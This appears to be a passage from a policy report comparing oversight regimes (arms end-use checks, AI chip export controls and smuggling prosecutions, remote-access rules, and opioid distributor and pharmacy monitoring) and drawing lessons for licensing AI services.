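Inspectors can find it awkward to report some buyers because the exporting country doesn't want to lose them. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examined weapons and equipment that the US government supplies directly to other governments. Defense Department staff at embassies must make at least one routine check each quarter. For more sensitive weapons, they check serial numbers every year and inspect security at the storage site. They report suspected violations to the State Department, which must investigate them and tell Congress about any unauthorised transfer and any substantial violation.

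By February 2025 the Defense Department's tracking system listed 158 incidents, most of which the State Department had learned about since 2019. Over the same period State reported three violations to Congress. In one, a government had failed to secure American equipment properly. In the other two, both in the same country, a hostile armed group was operating American vehicles.

The 155 incidents were suspected violations, so they don't show that State concealed 155 actual ones. Some may have been as minor as the wrong lock on a storeroom. But State could not show that it had assessed most of them. Its tracker had no information about the status or findings of investigations into 76 incidents, including 43 closed ones. One official hadn't investigated a report that an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile, although the tracker gave the serial number and listed the case as closed.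 GAO also studied 12 incidents closely and found that State could document its findings for only two. The United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries concerned while the 12 investigations were open.

Embassy staff do not report every suspicion to State. Staff in four countries said they might try to fix a security problem with the host government before reporting it, and a Defense Department official said staff might not report poorly secured night vision devices for fear of damaging relations. State had never told them clearly what to report. State agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which included setting deadlines for investigations and recording the results.

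The checks are also better at finding missing weapons than at finding misuse. An inspector can count missiles and look for broken seals, but can't tell from a helicopter in its hangar where it flew last month. News reports or social media revealed at least 12 of the listed incidents, and in 15 the foreign government itself reported a problem.

### Inspecting AI customers

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could check every request for misuse, without sending anyone abroad or choosing a sample, but people would still have to deal with what its software flagged. If the software flagged one conversation in 10,000 on a service with 10 million conversations a day, staff would receive 1,000 cases daily. The Commerce Department, which had far fewer cases to handle, lost track of 99 checks in five years. A licensing authority would therefore need to ask how much the software scans,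 how long flagged cases stay open and what happens to the customer afterwards.

There are few enough large data centres that officials could inspect all of them rather than a sample, but counting the chips wouldn't show what a customer was using them for.

An inspector would learn much less from a post-shipment check on a customer that holds a copy of a model's weights. The inspector could test the security of the computers and see who has access, but finding the file in place wouldn't rule out that someone had copied it. A visit would be most useful before the customer receives the file, which is when the Commerce Department makes the fewest of its checks.

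## AI chips that reached barred buyers

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) and has revised the rules several times since. Smugglers have still moved chips to China in schemes worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese firms have also lawfully rented computing power from chips in other countries.

### Which sales need a licence

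US officials decide which chips to control mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP). The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The strictest category generally starts at 4,800. Servers that contain these chips need a licence too.

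A seller needs a licence to send such chips to China, or to supply any company, in any country, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The seller therefore has to find out who will use the chips, where they will be and who owns the buyer. A sale to an American customer inside the United States needs no export licence, and until November 2026 most sales to buyers in Singapore or Malaysia didn't need one either.

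Some chips can now go to China legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a seller can't ship more than half as many of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, an independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves, and the buyer must screen its own remote users.

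### Three criminal cases

The best-established case is that of Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, who pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million of the money came from China. Prosecutors separately charged two other men and seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026.

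The chain failed at the reseller. Prosecutors allege that people in the wider scheme bought chips through straw purchasers, who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. No official had to approve such a sale, so the only check was the seller's own questions about the customer, which a buyer could pass by lying.

In the largest case, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to break export law, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The case concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American company whose co-founder is one of the defendants (Gerut, 2026). According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of the servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their end user. At least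 $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025.

The alleged failure in this case was a false end user in an intermediary country. The buyer's documents had to satisfy Super Micro's compliance team, and prosecutors say that two of the defendants, both senior people at Super Micro, helped prepare false ones. Officials visit only a tiny share of exported goods, so the compliance team was the main safeguard, and it depended on information from colleagues who wanted the sale. The defendants also allegedly set out to deceive company auditors in August 2025 and Commerce Department inspectors later. The inspection had the same weakness as the paperwork, because inspectors see what the buyer shows them.

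On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against another man in the case, Shuwei Shao, in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors now allege that part of the diversion was for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and its customers. Shao runs a Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). One of the original defendants was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the first charges. Super Micro has said it is cooperating with the authorities, and Gerut notes that the company had broken export rules before.

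The alleged failure is simplest in a third case, from October 2026, because the accused is the exporter. Federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on three counts. He allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). He and the Super Micro defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

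### How many chips got through

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so published estimates rest on indirect evidence. Grunewald and Fist, writing in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, used press reports and other public evidence to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew of the deals. If a chip and its share of a server cost about $50,000, that is at least 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at the same pace. This is roughly comparable to the think tank's median, although it covers a different year. At the same price, the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case would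 hold about 10,000 chips, so one network could have moved as many chips in three weeks as the lowest estimate gives for all of 2024.

Nvidia long disputed that smuggling was a serious problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

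Huang still maintains that Nvidia complied with the law. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. That claim could be true even if many of Nvidia's customers were diverting chips, because it depends on what the company believed. Huang also denied thinking that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. The statement does not estimate how many chips were smuggled.

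Nvidia has created a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls, and it has developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. Huang argued that no company can stop smuggling alone. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying to justify sales to China and asked why the government had let Nvidia make them (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators also questioned Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Such relationships may give a gatekeeper personal as well as commercial reasons to trust a customer.

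### What prosecutions miss

Court cases, like the embargo investigations of arms sales, don't show how often a chain fails. The Houston case, the California case and the three weeks in the Super Micro case total about $970 million, most of it still only alleged. All smuggling would come to about $1.9 billion if prosecutors have found half of it, or about $19 billion if they have found a twentieth, and the cases don't show which figure is closer.

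The cases that reach court probably differ from those that don't, too. Prosecutors most easily charge people who live in the United States or travel there, so resellers who trade among themselves abroad are less likely to be charged. Careful smugglers are also harder to catch. Investigations take years, so a burst of charges in 2026 reflects what people did in 2024 and 2025. It also reflects how many investigators the government assigned, so more prosecutions could mean more smuggling, better enforcement or both.

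Researchers could narrow the range by measuring how much separate searches overlap, a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose prosecutors know of 20 smuggling networks and journalists have independently found 15, including five of the prosecutors' 20. The journalists found a quarter of the prosecutors' networks, so their 15 are probably about a quarter of all networks, which would make 60 in total. Real searches aren't independent, since journalists follow prosecutions and prosecutors read the news. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

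### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network wasn't subject to its export regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014 (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The exported item was the chip, so no export to China took place if the chip stayed in the data centre that had lawfully bought it.

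Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Neither an end-use check nor an ordinary promise not to re-export would have stopped this, because the chips stayed with the approved buyer.

The owner of rented chips can still cut a customer off. But a few months' rental may be enough to train a model, and the customer keeps the model when the rental ends.

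### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States made export licences for chips depend partly on whom the receiving data centre serves. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence, whatever the destination, if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it's highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking whom a data centre serves. Officials will judge applications case by case.

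Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, counted at one data centre or across several that work together as a unit. That is about 760 H100s, which would need about five months at full speed to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which ControlAI's proposed training licence would begin to apply. In practice they would take longer, because no large group of chips runs at full speed all the time. So the rule leaves out small rentals but covers most of those that would matter for training a powerful model.

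The licence requirement continues after delivery. A data centre that bought chips to serve other customers needs a licence if it later begins supplying Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it wasn't a party to the original export. Data centres already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Arms exporters, by contrast, have to rely on the buyer's promise about later use.

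The rule also addresses smuggling. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because officials consider the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. If these requirements had applied in 2024, exports to the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case might have needed a licence, depending on where it was. An official, as well as the seller's compliance team, would then have examined the company's claim to be the end user.

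Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including their indirect owners. Much of the work therefore falls to firms that lose business when they find a problem. A data centre in Thailand, for instance, would have to trace the owners of a newly formed company that wants to rent 1,000 chips. A false end user could deceive the data centre, as others have deceived chip sellers, and the data centre probably has fewer compliance staff than Nvidia.

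A customer could also rent 500 chips from each of several unrelated data centres and stay below the threshold at each one. This would be less efficient for training a large model, which works best when the chips have fast connections to one another. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether officials would count the sites together, and whether to keep computing for Chinese customers separate.

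The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Enforcing it therefore requires knowing whether a customer is running a recommender or training a general model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Telling one kind of AI training from another is a different task, and nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

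The bureau calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls, since Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain the chips physically. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the bureau's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers are contestable. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have an interest in disputing those statements.

### The Remote Access Security Act

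Congress could give the control a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access itself. The bill was still pending in early December.

The requirement in the November rule applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred, so the rule has to treat a change of customer as a kind of transfer. If a judge rejected that reading, existing data centres could be free to rent to anyone. The bill would cover remote access without that interpretation. It would also give the department power over remote use of other controlled technology, a broader discretion that companies may resist. The government's order of June 2026 raised the separate question of whether querying an AI model counts as an export.

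### Customer checks by cloud providers

Before the November rule, people had already proposed making cloud companies verify who their customers are. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, as Ansari describes it, providers would count the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning as the total approaches a regulatory threshold. They would not need to read the customer's data or code. They would also verify the customer's identity, owners and key staff, and ask what the computing is for.

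Such a count works only if one provider sees all the work. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can split the job among several others or move to another country. A shared register would solve that, but rival companies would have to tell one another, or a regulator, who their large customers are. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global chip registry, customer checks and verification of where chips are after a sale. They say existing tools could support this, but concede that it would need political will and international agreement that don't yet exist.

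Governments have tried narrower versions. President Biden's 2023 order combined such checks with reports on large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari treats the order as a sign that such reporting is workable, but notes that nobody tested its accuracy against customers who were trying to cheat. The lack of testing seems to weaken that evidence a good deal.

Officials can also approve data centres in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended an existing programme for trusted foreign buyers to include data centres, which could then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. This lets a small agency study a few operators closely instead of many shipments briefly. But one approval covers every customer of the data centre, so a mistaken approval lets through much more than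 a mistaken licence would.

### Whether the controls worked

Huang has argued that the controls harm the United States. In May 2025 he called them a failure, saying that Nvidia had lost much of its Chinese market and that the controls had pushed Chinese firms to develop their own chips. In his milder December testimony, he wrote that American interests are best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, provided that the United States gets the best chips first and more of them than any other country. Nvidia would profit from that policy, which is a reason for caution about his argument but doesn't refute it. Curl and Rozenshtein also suspect that the controls encouraged Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently.

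Other evidence suggests that the controls do restrict the companies they were meant to slow. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The smuggling cases also suggest this, since buyers would hardly pay intermediaries and risk seizure if they could get equally good chips at home. Scott and Warren both treat the leaks as a reason to tighten enforcement, not to abandon the controls.

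Much of the disagreement is about what to compare. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought a million advanced chips in a year without the controls, and smugglers brought in 140,000. The controls would have stopped 86 percent of the purchases. If the companies then made up half of the shortfall by renting chips abroad or buying Chinese ones, they would be 43 percent short of the million. Both figures are consistent with the same smuggling estimate, and nobody can observe how many chips the companies would have bought without the controls.

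Ansari makes a different criticism, about the design of the controls. They assume that somebody can verify who uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through other countries and stop restricted buyers from renting chips. The original rules provided no way to do any of this. The November rule creates duties to do some of it, but gives data centres and exporters no new way to check what customers tell them.

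Chip prices in China would be better evidence than the number of arrests of whether the controls are making chips scarce there. If smuggled chips cost hardly more there than lawful ones do elsewhere, the controls are not making them scarce, but a large premium that lasts for years would mean that they are, even if many chips get through.

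## Pharmacies and drug distributors as gatekeepers

For about fifty years, American drug distributors and pharmacies have had a legal duty to monitor their customers, much like the one data centres acquired in November 2026. Lawsuits over the opioid epidemic have produced a detailed record of how distributors and pharmacies carried out that duty. The manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors who supplied the pills generally held valid registrations, so the epidemic shows how licensing works when it covers the whole supply chain.

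### What each licence holder must check

In the federal appeals court opinion *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, Keenan (2025) explains that the DEA inspects firms registered under the Controlled Substances Act and monitors the flow of drugs, but lacks the resources to scrutinise every firm. The firms therefore have to police themselves.

A distributor must look into a pharmacy's history before accepting it as a customer. Its system for spotting suspicious orders must then flag any of unusual size or frequency, or any that depart substantially from a normal pattern.

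Lawyers argued for years about whether distributors must hold back suspicious orders as well as report them. The DEA said in 2007 that they must. A federal appeals court held in 2017 that a distributor may ship a suspicious order only if it investigates and finds that diversion is unlikely. The panel that handled West Virginia's opioid lawsuits ruled that distributors had always had this duty, reasoning that controls can't work if pills leave the warehouse before anyone checks the order (West Virginia Judiciary, 2022).

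A pharmacist shares responsibility with the doctor for each prescription. This is called a "corresponding responsibility". A pharmacy that knowingly fills an illegitimate prescription faces civil penalties, according to the DEA (2016). The usual warning signs include repeated requests for early refills, dangerous combinations of drugs, and a doctor known to run a "pill mill", a practice that hands out prescriptions without a medical reason.

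Unlike these duties, the production quota doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about a customer. If the DEA sets the national quota low enough, pills that might have been diverted are never made. But a low quota also limits the supply for patients who need the drugs.

### 76 billion pills

Manufacturers and distributors have to report their opioid sales to a DEA database called ARCOS (the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System). The agency can use it to see how many pills each pharmacy has bought, and from whom. The detailed records stayed confidential until 2019, when The Washington Post and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper won access to them in court. The Post counted 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped between 2006 and 2012, or about 35 a year for every person in the United States. Yearly shipments grew from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion over that period.

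Six companies shipped about three-quarters of these opioids. McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen are wholesalers, while Walgreens, CVS and Walmart are retailers that supplied their own pharmacies. When a chain's warehouse filled an order from one of its own pharmacies, the company was checking itself. The appeals court put the three wholesalers' share of opioid distribution at 90 percent, but that figure probably leaves out the chains' shipments to their own pharmacies.

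The court reported 122.1 pills per person between 2006 and 2014 for Cabell County, West Virginia, and its main city, Huntington. It called this a total, but it is almost certainly a yearly average, since a nine-year total of 122 would put one of the hardest-hit places in the country far below the national figure. As a yearly average, it is more than three times the national one, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same drugs.

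In a given year, the top 1 percent of prescribers in Cabell County prescribed over 40 percent of the pills. One of them, Deleno Webb, prescribed more than 14 million pills between 1997 and 2017, or about 1,800 a day. Another, Philip Fisher, prescribed more than 10 million by 2012. Both eventually lost their medical licences for excessive prescribing.

### Independent and chain pharmacies

The economists Janssen and Zhang (2023) used the ARCOS records in *Retail Pharmacies and Drug Diversion during the Opioid Epidemic* and found that independent pharmacies dispensed 39.1 percent more opioids than chain pharmacies, and 60.5 percent more OxyContin, a slow-release brand of oxycodone. In their 2020 working paper, which had slightly higher estimates, they used orders from 2006 to 2012 and compared pharmacies in the same ZIP code, so that both kinds served similar neighbourhoods.

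Independent pharmacies might still have had sicker customers, so Janssen and Zhang made two further comparisons. First, they found that opioid dispensing fell at independent pharmacies that became part of a chain. Second, they used a 2010 change to OxyContin, when its maker made the tablets harder to crush. This deterred people who snorted or injected the drug but made no difference to patients who swallowed it for pain. If the independents' extra sales had all gone to genuine patients, the gap between independent and chain pharmacies should have stayed about the same. Janssen and Zhang concluded instead that non-medical demand accounted for at least a third of the gap in OxyContin dispensing.

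If a chain pharmacy sells 100 boxes of OxyContin and an independent one sells 160, at least 20 of the extra 60 boxes would have gone to non-medical use. That is about an eighth of the independent's sales. The true share could be much larger, because the comparison leaves out non-medical sales common to both kinds of pharmacy.

ARCOS labels some small regional chains as independents, which could make the comparison between independents and chains less accurate. Janssen and Zhang check for this in their *Online Appendix* by separating owners with one, two, three, and four or more shops.

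The owner of an independent pharmacy keeps the profit on every extra sale, whereas a chain's pharmacist is an employee. A chain also has more to lose from a scandal, which can damage thousands of shops at once. These differences fit the results, which show that chains were better gatekeepers than neighbouring independents, but not that they were good ones.

### Limits that rose with sales

The three wholesalers identified suspicious orders in much the same way. Each set a monthly limit on the opioids a pharmacy could buy, and its staff held and reviewed any order that reached the limit. The DEA did not prescribe or endorse a formula, so each company chose its own.

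| Wholesaler | Monthly limit for a pharmacy |
|---|---|
| AmerisourceBergen | Three times the pharmacy's average over the previous four months |
| Cardinal Health | Four times the average for pharmacies of similar size |
| McKesson | A multiple of the pharmacy's own past purchases |

A limit based on a customer's own history rises as the customer buys more. Suppose a pharmacy has been buying 1,000 pills a month, and its wholesaler recalculates its limit every month using the first formula. The pharmacy could order almost 3,000 the next month, then about 4,500, 7,100 and 11,700, without reaching its limit. A limit based on similar pharmacies is harder for one customer to push up, but it still rises if they all buy more.

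The wholesalers also raised limits manually, often when a pharmacy was about to reach its limit. AmerisourceBergen adjusted one pharmacy's limit because opioids were its main business, and less than a year later the DEA blocked that pharmacy from buying them. An AmerisourceBergen employee told some customers that they were near their limits and could ask for an increase, to prevent "a bunch of orders" from being reported to the DEA. Some McKesson employees testified that they investigated before agreeing to an increase, while others called increases "almost automatic".

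Wholesalers told the DEA about few of the orders that exceeded their limits. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen recorded 775 orders above the limit from one Cabell County pharmacy and reported 16 of them. Cardinal reported only a handful of orders a year. A large order can have an innocent explanation, so a low reporting rate doesn't prove that the wholesalers broke the law. But the wholesalers profited from the orders, set the limits that triggered a review, and decided which orders were suspicious.

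### The West Virginia case

Cabell County and Huntington sued the three wholesalers in 2017. They argued that the shipments were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a public right, such as public health. They proposed a 15-year, $2.5 billion plan for prevention and treatment.

Judge David Faber heard 70 witnesses in 2021 and ruled for the wholesalers in 2022. He held that West Virginia's nuisance law didn't cover the sale of medicines. He also held that the wholesalers only had to avoid supplying pharmacies that were in effect part of the illicit market, and that they had met this duty.

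The appeals court reversed the ruling in October 2025. Keenan wrote that a distributor has to examine each order, because much of the damage is already done by the time a pharmacy has become part of the illicit market. She sent the case back for Faber to decide under the correct standard, without finding that the wholesalers had broken the law.

In November 2026 Faber ruled for the wholesalers again (Jenkins 2026, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*). He found that most doctors had prescribed in good faith under the medical standards of the time, and that overprescribing, as distinct from illegal prescribing, had driven the volume of opioids. Wholesalers received bulk orders and did not see individual prescriptions, so he asked how filling those orders could be unreasonable. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they would appeal. The communities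 had wanted closer scrutiny of the pharmacies that placed the larger orders (Beck 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules*).

Faber is right that a wholesaler doesn't handle prescriptions, but the wholesalers could have learned a good deal about the most extreme doctors. A data expert testified at the trial that the wholesalers had access to dispensing data that would have identified such doctors. Webb and Fisher were on a list of frequent prescribers of troublesome drugs that one pharmacy had emailed to AmerisourceBergen. According to the appeals court, nobody disputed that the wholesalers had access to information about how much these two prescribed.

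The three wholesalers separately agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle thousands of lawsuits by state and local governments (Carrier Management, 2025). Communities in West Virginia stayed out of that settlement, hoping to recover more, but Cabell County and Huntington have so far won nothing at trial. Elsewhere, the supreme courts of Ohio, Oklahoma and Maine rejected opioid nuisance claims for different reasons, while federal judges in Alaska, California and Washington state allowed such claims to go ahead.

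### Pharmacists who refused

Companies in the opioid business have agreed to pay American governments more than $50 billion over the last decade, according to *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (Richer, 2026). Companies usually settle without admitting anything, as they did in the three most recent federal settlements with pharmacy chains, so the payments show how much ending the lawsuits was worth to them but don't prove the accusations.

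| Chain | Settlement | Amount | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walgreens | April 2025 | $300 million, or up to $350 million if the company changes hands | Filled millions of invalid prescriptions between 2012 and 2023 |
| Walmart | August 2026 | $50 million | Filled thousands of invalid prescriptions from 2013 on |
| CVS | October 2026 | $315 million | Filled prescriptions from known pill mills |

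In the Walmart case, the government alleged that pharmacists sent the company's compliance team thousands of forms recording prescriptions they had refused to fill, and that the forms identified certain doctors as running pill mills. DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026) quotes an email in which a compliance director called "driving sales and patient awareness" a far better use of managers' time than analysing those reports. If the allegations are true, a patient turned away by one Walmart pharmacist could take the same prescription to another Walmart.

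Walgreens allegedly made it harder for its pharmacists to refuse prescriptions. The Justice Department's *Walgreens agrees to pay up to $350M* describes claims that the company pressed pharmacists to fill prescriptions quickly, refused to share its data on prescribers with them, and prevented them from warning one another about certain doctors. Former employees filed four of the lawsuits that the settlement resolved. In the settlement, Walgreens agreed to check for seven years that its pharmacies have enough staff to meet their legal duties, and to block prescriptions from doctors it learns are writing illegitimate ones.

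The government's complaint against CVS similarly alleged that thin staffing, performance targets and incentive pay led pharmacists to rush through prescriptions without checking them. Rite Aid, another chain, allegedly filled hundreds of thousands of unlawful prescriptions between 2014 and 2019, according to the National Law Review.

These cases complicate the comparison in the ARCOS data, where chains look safer than independents. A salaried pharmacist may have little to gain from an extra sale, but the company can use targets and bonuses to give the pharmacist an owner's incentive to sell more.

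The penalties seem to have had limited effect. The DEA revoked the registrations of two CVS pharmacies in Florida in 2012, and the company later paid $22 million, according to DEA's *United States Reaches $22 Million Settlement Agreement With CVS For Unlawful Distribution* (2015). In a separate $8 million settlement, CVS acknowledged that some of its Maryland pharmacies had not fully met their obligations between 2008 and 2012. The government sued CVS in 2024 over similar conduct. If "millions" of prescriptions means at least two million, the Walgreens settlement comes to at most $175 per prescription, although the government says it based the amount on what the company could afford.

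### Licensed doctors and legal drugs

CVS has said that every prescription in the 2024 lawsuit was for an FDA-approved drug and was written by a practitioner the government had licensed to prescribe it (Fortune, 2024). It has also complained that the government holds pharmacists to vague and changing standards. Walgreens strongly disagreed with the government's legal theory, according to Fox Business' *Walgreens to pay up to $350M for filling illegal opioid prescriptions*. After the 2025 appeal, AmerisourceBergen told The Record, in a statement carried by Legal Newsline, that distributors walk a "legal and ethical tightrope" between providing medicines and preventing diversion.

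This defence is reasonable for the typical prescription. A pharmacist hasn't examined the patient, and refusing a genuine prescription can leave the patient in pain. Most doctors who prescribed more opioids in the 1990s and 2000s were following the medical advice of the time, and the trial court found no evidence that the wholesalers helped change that advice.

The defence is much weaker for a doctor who prescribes 1,800 pills a day. The law gives pharmacists their own responsibility because a doctor's licence doesn't guarantee that every prescription is legitimate. If the pharmacist could rely entirely on the doctor's licence, and the wholesaler on the pharmacy's, one bad doctor would get past every later check, as someone with a stolen identity got past the invented AI company's checks.

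### Payment by volume or a late regulator

Wholesalers and pharmacies earned money from the sales they were supposed to limit, which explains why they put up so little resistance to the flood. The ownership study, the wholesalers' generous increases and the email about driving sales all support this. But payment by volume doesn't explain why orders grew, because these companies had always earned more by selling more, and the flood began only after doctors' standards changed in the 1990s.

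The other explanation is that the DEA acted too late. The agency had all the ARCOS data, whereas until 2018 a wholesaler couldn't look up what its rivals were shipping to the same pharmacy. All three wholesalers showed the DEA their monitoring systems, and it didn't object to the designs. In a 2019 review, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the DEA had been slow to respond to the epidemic. The agency raised the oxycodone quota by more than 400 percent between 2002 and 2013 and made no significant cut until 2017. From 2013 it rarely used its strongest power, which is to suspend a registration immediately.

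McKesson's record suggests that earlier pressure would have helped. The company reported almost no suspicious orders in 2008 and 2009, then reported more after the DEA reprimanded it. By 2013 it had tightened its procedures and was raising customers' order limits less often. The record doesn't show how many diverted pills this prevented, and it covers only one company. Still, the DEA could have expected firms to resist turning away good customers, and only the DEA had both the full sales data and the power to stop the sales. Its delay seems the more important failure, though the companies' incentives made the delay do much more harm.

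Stricter enforcement also has drawbacks. *Anatomy of Opioid Diversion* (Gui, Qin and Xiao, 2025) found that aggressive crackdowns on pharmacies drove a substantial share of non-medical users to the black market, and suggested that this may have contributed to the rise of heroin and fentanyl. Cracking down before many people had become addicted would probably have pushed fewer users towards those drugs.

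### The pharmacist's place in the AI supply chain

The company that runs the AI service a user logs in to, whether a deployer or a developer that sells access directly, is in a similar position to the pharmacist. It is the last party that can refuse the user, and it loses money by refusing. A cloud provider is more like the drug wholesaler, because it can measure how much computing a customer buys but does not normally see what the customer does with it.

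One weakness of the comparison is that an AI company has no prescriber to rely on. A pharmacist has a doctor's judgment that the patient needs the drug, and can phone the doctor to check it, while an AI company often has only the user's own account of why they need an answer. The certificates Wybitul proposed would fill part of this gap, but a biosafety certificate shows that someone has training, not that they need a particular answer.

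The AI company is better placed than the pharmacist in another respect. It can examine what its users ask, over months if necessary, and cut them off, whereas a pharmacist doesn't see what happens to the tablets.

The two also differ in who refuses requests. At Walmart, individual pharmacists decided whether to refuse a prescription, and each had a professional licence to protect. At an AI company, software handles most refusals, and a small central team can loosen the rules for every customer at once. The only counterpart to a pharmacist who fills in a refusal form against the company's wishes may be an employee who goes to the authorities.

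AI also has no equivalent of ARCOS. No American agency receives records of how much access each customer buys from each AI company, so a customer whom one company cuts off for suspicious requests can move to another without anyone seeing the pattern. A regulator with such records would still have to act on them faster than the DEA did.

The wholesalers' limits are probably the easiest part of this history to repeat. An AI company might allow each customer a certain number of flagged requests before a person reviews the account, and the sales team might ask to raise the limit for a large client. A licensing authority could set the formula for the limit, or require the company to report and explain every increase.

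## Prescription monitoring and its measured effects

Every US state now has a prescription monitoring programme, and most have must-access laws. Because states adopted these measures at different times, researchers can measure what changed when separate gatekeepers began to share information.

### What the databases record

When a pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug, it reports the drug, dose and date, and who prescribed and received it. Doctors, pharmacists and the police can search the records, according to NBER's *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022).

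The early programmes mainly served law enforcement. As Buchmueller and Carey (2017) describe in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, some states barred doctors from searching the records, and some made it illegal for the programme to warn a doctor about a patient. Even where doctors could search, few did. In the first year of Florida's voluntary programme, fewer than one doctor in ten created a login. Two years after Rhode Island opened its database to doctors, officials estimated that doctors checked it for 10 percent of prescriptions. Doctors complained about the paperwork and said that a list of prescriptions was hard to interpret.

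Must-access laws quickly increased the use of prescription monitoring databases. When New York's took effect in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000. In Kentucky, the share of eligible prescribers who had registered rose from about 33 to 95 percent within a few months of the state's July 2012 law.

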